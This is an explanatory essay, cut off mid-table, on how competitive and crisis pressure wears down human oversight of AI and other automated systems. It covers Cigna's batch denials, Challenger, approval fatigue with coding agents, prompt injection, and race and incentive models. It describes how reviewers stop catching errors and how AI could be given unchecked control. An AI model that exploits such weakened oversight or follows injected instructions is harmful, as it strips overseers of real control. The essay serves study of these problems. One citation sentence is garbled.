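# How competitive and crisis pressure erodes human oversight of deployed AI

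## What human oversight of a deployed AI system consists of

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do, while the system is in use, to check what it produces and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Companies and armies promise such oversight, and some laws require it. But checking takes time, which people are short of in a war, a commercial race or the last weeks before a political deadline. Pressure here means any military, commercial or political urgency that gives people more to lose by taking time to check.

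In autumn 2021 a Maryland physician, Nick van Terheyden, had a blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test "not medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the letter. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records and former employees' accounts to reconstruct how Cigna denied such claims. Software compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests Cigna accepted for it and flagged any mismatch. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one of them said. Over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. An outside reviewer later found van Terheyden's test justified, and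 Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that doctors had denied claims without examining them. The software was a simple matching list without machine learning, but the arrangement is still standard for a decision-support system, in which software recommends an action and a person decides. Insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and a doctor had signed every one of these denials.

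### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation usually describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts.

- With a **human in the loop**, the system acts only after a person authorises the action. Cigna's doctors were in the loop.
- With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone, which The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes, destroys incoming Russian drones under supervision, and nobody approves each intercept.
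- With a **human out of the loop**, the system acts with no person authorising, watching or able to intervene in time. The last two words matter: someone holding a stop button that works only after the missile has landed is out of the loop.

A NASA review used the term "human in the loop" in 1965, but the best-known definitions of such terms come from weapons policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* matches human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop to the semiautonomous, human-supervised and autonomous categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

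In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should drop the scheme, partly because a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves, raise the same problem. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run in an "auto mode" in which a second AI model, a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's commands in place of the user. One customer, the self-driving firm Nuro, leaves agents running overnight, and engineers review the finished code in the morning. Those engineers are in the loop for the code but not for the hundreds of commands that produced it, which ran while they slept.

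DiNapoli's other, more damaging complaint is that "human in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, so a careful review and a 1.2-second click both qualify.

### Formal and effective oversight

Formal oversight is the review that rules, contracts or product settings say takes place. Effective oversight is review by someone with the time, information, skill and authority to catch and stop an error. Formal oversight can continue for years after effective oversight has almost disappeared. In the Cigna case, formal oversight was complete. The doctors had the skill, but according to ProPublica they had neither the patient's file nor the time to read it, so effective oversight was close to nil.

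Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning an action that changes the outcome; a broken stop button gives only what they call a "pseudo-option". The overseer also needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to see the risk and know what would avert it. The third condition is self-control, which covers attention as well as will, so it fails if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, because an overseer who does not want to prevent the harm will not prevent it. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared these cases, and an employer who counts speed gives its reviewers a reason to want something other than a correct decision.

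Advisers in Polish job centres had the formal power to overrule an algorithm but lacked the authority to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, the algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides altogether.

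*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. It warns that a bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control. By this standard, a log showing that a human approved every action is evidence only of formal oversight. Measuring effective oversight requires finding out how many real or planted errors the reviewers caught.

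Formal rules differ widely in how much oversight they require. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* is among the more demanding. It requires that people be able to oversee systems classed as high-risk "effectively", which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them safely. But it sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. The American rule on weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out does not mean a human in the loop. A commander can meet the requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

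### Four ways to lose oversight

Effective oversight can disappear because someone changes the rules, the organisation loses reviewers, reviewers have less time for each case, or their attention fades. War, commercial rivalry and political deadlines can each cause any of these changes.

**A rule change** is the most visible kind of loss, since it comes with a date and a text. Claude Code used to ask its user, by default, before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most of its subscription plans would use the classifier by default instead. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the US secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the stated purpose was to keep pace with AI capabilities.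 A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risk that a fast revision would compress testing or curtail operators' judgement. The order alone doesn't prove a loss, since an update can also tighten a rule. EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The campaign group EDRi (2026) attributes the delay to intense pressure from industry, Germany and sympathetic politicians.

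**Oversight can lose its reviewers** while the rule requiring review stays in place. One Ukrainian brigade lost up to seventy percent of its drone operators in a single week, The Cipher Brief reports. A company can lay reviewers off or never hire them. Alan Muney, whose team built Cigna's system, told ProPublica that manual review of every denial would mean hiring many more medical directors, which was "not efficient". A government could end up short of reviewers through a hiring freeze, or by launching a scheme on the promised day with only half the caseworkers in post.

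**The time per case shrinks.** Nobody has to decide on this one. It happens whenever cases multiply faster than staff, as an invented example shows. Ten reviewers work eight hours a day, which gives the team

10 × 8 × 3,600 = 288,000 seconds.

If ten reviewers each work eight hours a day and the software sends them 1,000 cases, they can spend 288 seconds on each. If it sends 10,000, they have about 29 seconds for each, though a person still approves every case. If a proper check takes two minutes, the team can properly check 2,400 of the 10,000 cases and approve the other 7,600 without one, or give every case about a quarter of the time it needs. To restore the original 288 seconds, the employer would have to find ninety more reviewers or let one day's cases take ten days, a delay that pressure makes unacceptable.

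Ukraine's Avengers platform, which analyses drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds, day and night, shared among the analysts on shift. The Cipher Brief asks at what point their validation becomes a fiction, but it doesn't measure how long they spend on each target. In commerce, the limit on time for each review may be an explicit target. Cigna's dashboards for early 2022 allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica report republished by the physicians' group PNHP, and medical directors complained that they could not do the work well in that time. (At four minutes each, the 300,000 batch denials would have taken 20,000 hours.) A minister who promises to clear a backlog by a certain date also limits the time for each file, because the number of files and the number of days are then fixed.

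**Attention fades.** A reviewer may have the time and still not look, for two reasons that are worth keeping apart.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. It can affect reviewers even when they are not tired. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy dropped at every level of experience when the suggestion was wrong.

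Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine approval requests. To measure it, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own code may well do better than 17%. Anthropic also had a product to justify. The decline within the session is the more telling result, and it fits what programmers say about themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026)

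Participants in a study of software practitioners said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when rushed. High approval rates are weaker evidence of careless review. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently still read some of what they approve.

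Combat exhaustion and an office delivery date can both make reviewers' scrutiny fade faster, and so, presumably, can a stack of near-identical files in a ministry the week before a deadline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a slower effect, in which people who rely on automation for long periods lose practice in the skills that checking requires. Sleep or a lighter caseload would not fully restore their ability to review.

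One kind of loss can lead to another. With fewer reviewers, each has less time per case and skims more. Reduced attention can also be used to justify changing the rule. Anthropic justified its new default partly by the finding that testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. If those figures carry over to ordinary use, the change made the product safer even though it removed a formal human check, so removing human approval does not necessarily reduce protection.

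### Five views of the problem

There is little agreement on why oversight weakens under pressure, or on whether the weakening lasts.

- **Drift:** organisations skip a check, nothing bad follows, and the omission becomes normal practice, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance.
- **Competition:** careful review costs time and money that rivals do not spend, so even an organisation that values it cannot afford to keep it.
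- **Emergency:** when missiles are in the air or people are waiting for urgent help, delay does more harm than the errors a reviewer would have caught.
- **Weak from the start:** human approval never caught many errors, so pressure takes away less than it seems to.
- **Recovery:** courts, regulators, professions and the organisations themselves keep control through a crisis or regain it afterwards.

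## The argument that organisations drift into dropping their checks

The drift view grew out of the study of accidents, especially the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986 it broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas had burned through. Engineers had known for more than four years that gas was damaging these seals, and NASA had reviewed this flight, like every other, at four levels before launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan set out to explain how the fault got through so many checks.

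### How burnt seals became normal

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, initially expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Each joint had two rings so that the secondary could hold if the primary failed. In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review for the third flight.

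Tests in 1982 persuaded managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, that the secondary ring could stop working once pressure bent the joint open. That December they reclassified the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Commission that the purpose of the waiver was to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this.

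In February 1984 two more rings came back burnt. By then engineers had calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it had still held pressure in a laboratory test. The erosion had shown that the joint was not working as designed, but NASA relied on that margin of about five percent to accept it as a normal part of flying, up to a permitted maximum.

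In January 1985, on the coldest shuttle launch so far, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), gas got past a primary ring and for the first time heated a secondary one. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". In April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal and was burned to a depth of 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone solved the problem or justified an exception, but he waived it for six flights in a row.

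In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle disasters, Vaughan explains why each step looked reasonable to the people taking it. The warnings were mixed, because a flight with joint damage was often followed by one without, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur; Thiokol blamed the January damage partly on the worst temperature change in Florida's history. In time the warnings became routine, and the recurring damage seemed to show that the joint was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance. The group believes it has revised its standard for good reasons, even though an outsider sees it breaking that standard repeatedly.

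Vaughan insists that these people were conforming. They ran the tests, filled in the forms and sought waivers through the proper channels, and then felt they had done everything possible for safety. According to a summary of her account by Psych Safety, a website on safety research, nobody broke a rule.

In her explanation, schedule pressure determined which doubts anyone at NASA had time to pursue. NASA depended on Congress for its yearly budget and needed to fly on time. It still always grounded the shuttle for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but it would not stop for a long study of an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Doubts that nobody pursued therefore never became recognised dangers.

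Senior reviewers relied on the booster team for their information, a dependence that Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Before one 1985 flight, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the effect of cold had been cut to a one-page chart, without the temperature, by the time it reached the top-level review. Effective oversight was nearly gone even though every formal review took place. But Vaughan also writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and its history, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's evidence. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said that if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no backup, he would have insisted on a redesign. Part of what looks like a shared belief may have been ignorance among senior officials.

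### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. This alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah, who held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida at 8:45 that evening. According to testimony in the Presidential Commission's report, Thiokol recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest they had yet flown. Someone asked Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

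George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch, and no engineer spoke in favour of it. The senior manager, Jerry Mason, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about eleven o'clock Thiokol recommended launching.

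Lund later testified that the company had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening it was trying to prove that they were not ready, and it couldn't. In Vaughan's account, this reversal developed over years, because once a group regards flying with damaged rings as normal, anyone who wants to stop must provide the evidence. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying with some erosion, as long as conditions stayed within past experience.

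### Conformity or calculation

The Commission judged the managers more harshly. It concluded that Thiokol's leadership reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". On this account, the managers understood the danger and put the schedule and the contract ahead of safety.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. In July 1985 Boisjoly had written to Lund that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life". That December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system while engineers were still working on a repair. When the Commission's chairman asked why, the Thiokol engineer who had written the request replied, "Because I was asked to do it." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the series of decisions to Russian roulette because each safe flight seemed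 to justify another.

Vaughan rejects the comparison. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that engineering analysis and the safe return of later missions had convinced these people that it was safe to fly. She has the better case for the years up to early 1985, because the managers recorded the damage, paid for tests and briefed their superiors on at least some of it, which people hiding a gamble would be unlikely to do. Her account is weaker for the last six months, when a written warning of deaths was on file, and for the final night, when the engineers' objections were explicit. It is possible that drift brought the managers to that night's teleconference but a calculation about the customer decided its outcome. The managers' testimony, given soon after the shuttle was lost, will not show what they privately believed.

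The remedy depends on which account is right. If managers knowingly gambled, replacing them should help. After Challenger, NASA transferred or retired those responsible and rewrote many procedures. But in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had struck its wing, and NASA had come to accept foam strikes over many flights, much as it had accepted erosion. Vaughan takes this repetition, 17 years after Challenger, as proof that the cause lay in the organisation. She worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia and reached that conclusion, so she is not a neutral witness. Budget cuts and deadlines had also returned by then, and new managers could have knowingly taken the same gamble.

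### Gradients and helicopters

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen offered a more general model, which doesn't depend on anyone misreading a warning. He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff are overloaded, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures, which Rasmussen called gradients, move the work towards the limit of safe operation. Little pushes it back, because a saving appears in this month's accounts while the added risk may take years to show.

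Having several layers of protection can make this drift worse. If one person skips a check, another layer usually catches any error, so skipping it has no visible effect. People at every layer can then weaken their own checks without learning that the others are doing the same.

The model applies easily to human review. Suppose a reviewer spends 200 seconds on each file, then 150, then 100. At some point she starts missing errors, but she can't tell when unless somebody reports them back to her. A war or a commercial race steepens both gradients, since her employer wants more files cleared and she wants to get through the pile. Rasmussen proposed making the boundary visible and giving people practice in working near it, because a campaign urging everyone to take more care moves the work back from the boundary only temporarily.

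Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became a scholar of organisations, found a related process behind a friendly-fire disaster. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, while an Air Force radar plane was supervising the airspace. In *Friendly Fire* (2000) Snook traced how practice had drifted away from the rules for flying in the zone.

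The planners had written those rules for units that would depend closely on one another, but day to day the units worked mostly apart, and each adapted the rules to its own job. Inside the zone, the helicopter crews kept using a radio frequency and an electronic identification code meant for use outside it, and the controllers let them. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but the helicopters went in when their work required it. For years this didn't matter, until one morning when everyone's safety depended on everyone else having followed the written plan. The F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them. Their electronic query brought no clear friendly reply, they mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi gunships on a visual pass, and the controllers who might have stopped them said nothing.

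Snook called this practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. At NASA, a single community had examined the damage and persuaded itself to accept it, whereas over Iraq no group had accepted such a risk because none could see the whole arrangement. AI oversight split between companies could fail in the same way. A vendor might cut some of its warnings because customers review the output, while the customers' staff skim the output because the vendor has tested the product.

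### What a clean record is worth

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights sounds weighty, but a short calculation shows how little such a record can prove. Suppose that every flight carries the same chance *p* of losing the shuttle, whatever happened on the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24. The highest loss rate that the record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

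(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

Even after 24 flights without a loss, the loss rate could still be up to about 12% per flight, or one flight in every eight or nine. The true rate was probably much lower. The shuttle programme lost two of its 135 flights, along with their crews, which is a rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, the first 24 flights would all succeed about 70% of the time.

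Even this calculation makes the record look more reassuring than it was, because it assumes that each flight carried the same risk. Challenger's rings were at about 31°F (−1°C), 22 Fahrenheit degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The Commission found heat damage in the joints between booster segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. On the eve of the launch, the managers had compared only the flights with damage, which show no pattern with temperature on their own.

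Dividing three by the number of uneventful trials gives roughly the same upper limit. A programmer who has let an AI agent run 300 commands unread, with no harm done, has ruled out only a harm rate above about 1%. If the agent runs a thousand commands a week, ten of them could still be harmful. The programmer's record is also less trustworthy than NASA's, because a lost shuttle is obvious, while a leaked password or a subtle bug may go unnoticed for months or forever.

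### Drift and AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI system that reads them carries them out. Developers know that language models do not reliably follow the instructions they are given, especially when an attacker interferes, but companies still let model output trigger consequential actions. Because this usually goes well, they become less careful or drop human review. They assume that a system is secure because no attack has succeeded yet, the same mistake as with the 24 flights.

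In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a blog post on the essay, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care before prompt injection had caused economic harm that made headlines. The question is fair, but it also exposes a weakness in the argument, which is that the disaster it predicts has no date. The argument also fits some companies poorly. NASA drifted from a written standard, whereas a company that lets its agent act alone from the first day may be reckless but has no earlier standard to drift from. The charge fits best where a vendor tells users to check the output but no one, including the vendor, still expects them to.

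Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has been speaking about normalization of deviance since at least 2017. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he applies it to people who approve an agent's actions one after another. He says they do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to a nurse who answers every alarm on her first day in an emergency room but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency.

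This is closer to approval fatigue, which would also explain the decline among Anthropic's testers, than to what Vaughan described. The nurse starts ignoring the alarms, whereas NASA's engineers studied the O-rings for years and reached the wrong conclusion. Fewer and better alarms would help the nurse but would have done little for NASA, because the problem there was what people had agreed to count as an alarm.

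Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and whoever deployed it answers for the result even without having approved each step. Amazon sells AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe they can do without step-by-step approval. The Challenger record gives another reason for doubt. Mulloy told the Commission that he had "ultimate responsibility" for the boosters' readiness, yet he waived the constraint six times. Accountability restrains people who see a risk, but drift changes what they see as a risk. Amazon also sets fixed limits that prohibit destructive actions and cap each agent's privileges. These look more promising against drift because they hold regardless of what staff have come to regard as normal, at least until somebody loosens them.

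### Telling drift from a decision

Vaughan and Snook both started from a disaster and worked backwards, which can reveal a mechanism but is a poor way to learn how common it is. A fair test would also count the organisations that relaxed a check and came to no harm, and those that kept their standards under the same pressure. Researchers have studied the latter group in work on "high-reliability" organisations such as aircraft carriers.

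Relaxing a check is also sometimes correct. Thiokol had based its joint on that of the Titan, an Air Force rocket. In ground tests of the Titan's motors, gas pressure routinely reached the O-rings through gaps in the protective putty, but more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. If NASA had launched Challenger on a warm day and replaced the joint the following year, its tolerance of erosion might now look like sound engineering judgement. Vaughan similarly concedes that once Columbia was lost, people overlooked any accidents that the reforms after Challenger had prevented.

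The theory can also be made to fit almost any organisation. Rasmussen observed that nobody follows written rules to the letter, and Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* argues that investigators find "human error" largely because they compare what people did with the rulebook. Drift has the same problem, since anyone who looks for a gap between procedure and practice will find one in almost every workplace, including those where nothing has gone wrong. To explain anything, the theory has to predict something that would not also follow from a deliberate decision to cut checks.

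Drift differs most plainly from a decision to cut review in its timing. Someone makes the decision on a particular date, usually for an identifiable saving, so the time or staff spent on review drops all at once. Under drift, the written rule stays the same while the quality of review gradually declines, and nobody can say when it happened. Cigna's batch denials were therefore not drift, because the company built the system to work that way and one of its designers could explain why. Anthropic's change of default was also a decision.

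The trigger should also differ. Drift follows success, so it would lead people to relax checks after a run of uneventful cases, even if budgets and deadlines had not changed, and to tighten them, at least briefly, after a scare. Managers who knowingly trade safety for speed would relax checks when a deadline looms or a rival moves. NASA's history contains both patterns. The waiver of March 1983 came a week before a launch, while the worst damage of 1985 led to a launch constraint, though the constraint became ineffective. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon also tightened its checks after a scare, adding senior-engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes following a failure that lost it orders.

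People who have drifted can also be expected to log their exceptions openly and be puzzled when a newcomer objects, whereas people who know they are skipping a check have reason to leave it out of the records. Drift should also persist after the original managers have left and the rush is over, because new staff learn that this is how the work is done. Checks that were dropped deliberately should return once review is no longer a burden or someone else takes charge.

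An employer could test much of this directly by planting known errors among a review team's cases every month for a year or two, while keeping the rules, staffing and caseload steady. If the team caught fewer of the errors as months passed without an incident, and new recruits soon did no better than experienced reviewers, drift would be the likely cause. If the catch rate fell only when the caseload was later allowed to rise, lack of time would be enough to explain it. Neither Rehberger nor Brandwine offers such measurements, so for AI oversight the drift view is still mainly an argument from analogy.

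## The argument that competition makes human review too costly

Competition can lead an organisation to drop its checks even when it still believes in them, because review takes time and wages that a rival may not be spending. This differs from drift, in which the organisation comes to believe it can do without the checks.

### Rivals who delegate more

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, imagines companies handing over their work to AI in stages. At first, people check the AI's output carefully. After months or years in which nothing needed correcting, managers drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then set vaguer goals, such as running a whole marketing campaign, and give the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist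 "will simply be outcompeted".

The first half of this story is drift, in which managers trust a clean record as Mulloy trusted his 24 flights. Hendrycks adds selection between firms. Some managers may see the danger and keep their reviewers, but if that makes their firms slower and more expensive than their rivals, they lose customers, and the firms that remain copy the winners. Oversight could therefore disappear from an industry without any manager changing her mind.

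*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, adds speed and distrust. Once some firms or armies act at the pace of their machines, events move too fast for people to follow, and everyone else has a stronger reason to take people out. In one of the paper's fictional stories, military leaders insist for years on a human in the loop for major decisions and then phase it out. They would rather every country automated less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. A leader who sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI weapons, and a 99 percent chance of losing the war without them, may accept the 10 percent. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.)

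The paper's historical evidence is weaker. Ford developed the Pinto in 25 months while imports were taking its customers, and put the fuel tank where a rear collision could make it explode. Boeing rushed out a new model to compete with Airbus, with too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. Competition does seem to have led both companies to neglect safety, but mostly in designing and testing a product, which is different from supervising one in use. The paper also lists Challenger and Chernobyl as disasters that happened without much competition, so a missing safety check does not prove that competition was the cause.

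The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a more modest claim, that competition can lead companies or governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. This claim doesn't require careful firms to go bankrupt, only that each firm checks somewhat less than it would like because its competitors also check less. That is easier to defend, and it leaves room for a remedy, since firms that would all prefer more review might welcome a rule that binds them all. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended regulation and international agreements in 2023 for much the same reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat rivalry between states as a fact that voluntary pauses cannot change. They want armies to adopt AI weapons and to bring AI into command and control carefully, keeping "meaningful human control" while they compete.

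### A race with a choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far rivals would cut their precautions in a race to build the first powerful AI. In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

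A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε.

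- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × enmity, so it gains ε × *s* × enmity / μ.
- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*.

The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = μ / (*n* × enmity),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x* / (enmity × (*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but its lead over the runner-up limits how much safety it can choose. Its *s* is that lead divided by the enmity. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that the range of skill is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

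| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk generally rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also tends to rise with how much the teams know, which surprised the modellers. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that an ignorant team lacks. But if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. And if skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's skill as well as their own.

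The model is a poorer fit for systems already in use. It has one race, one winner and one decision about safety. Insurers that process claims with software share a market for years, make millions of small decisions and can restore a dropped check the next month. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the winner-takes-all assumption even for the most powerful AI, arguing that the catastrophic risks remaining after the race would limit what the winner could do with it. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out customers and courts, who might punish a careless firm.

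These omissions make the model too pessimistic about most markets, but two of its other assumptions are too optimistic. In the model, a team that causes a disaster always suffers from it, while a company whose software wrongly rejects a claim may never face any consequences. Teams in the model also set their level of safety directly, whereas a manager who wants careful review has to rely on someone else to do it, usually without being able to see how carefully that person is checking.

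### Paying someone to look for rare mistakes

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a "human-AI contracting paradox," in which an employer must pay reviewers more to stay vigilant as an AI system becomes more reliable. Reviewers who almost never find a mistake gain little by looking. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, even where people and AI together would give the best results, a company may therefore delay adopting the AI, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

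Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. The AI gets a task wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot observe, and catches an AI error with probability *q*(*e*), which reaches 1 at full effort. Effort has a cost to her, *c*(*e*), and each further bit of it costs at least as much as the last. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, so it is right with probability

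1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

Suppose her expected pay rises in a straight line with this accuracy, as it does if she earns a fixed sum for each correct answer. If she is also indifferent to risk, then to keep her effort above some chosen minimum the employer must pay her, per task, at least

*C* / *p*,

where *C* is a constant that depends on the chosen minimum. Each time the AI's error rate halves, this lower limit on her pay doubles.

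The proof compares the extra pay the reviewer earns from a little more effort with the burden of that effort. Her effort changes the answer only on tasks the AI got wrong, so its effect on accuracy is proportional to *p*. To make the effort worthwhile for her, the employer has to pay for accuracy at a rate proportional to 1/*p*. But the employer cannot tell her corrections from answers the AI had already got right, so it pays her the same high rate for both.

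With simple functions the numbers are easy to work out. Let the probability of correction equal the effort, *q*(*e*) = *e*, let effort cost *e*²/2, and let the reviewer earn a reward *R* per correct answer. What she expects from each task, after subtracting the cost of her effort, is

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2,

which is highest at *e* = *Rp*. Keeping her effort at 0.5, so that she catches half of the AI's errors, requires *R* = 0.5/*p*.

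| AI error rate | Reward needed to hold effort at 0.5 | Share of errors she catches if the reward stays at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50% |
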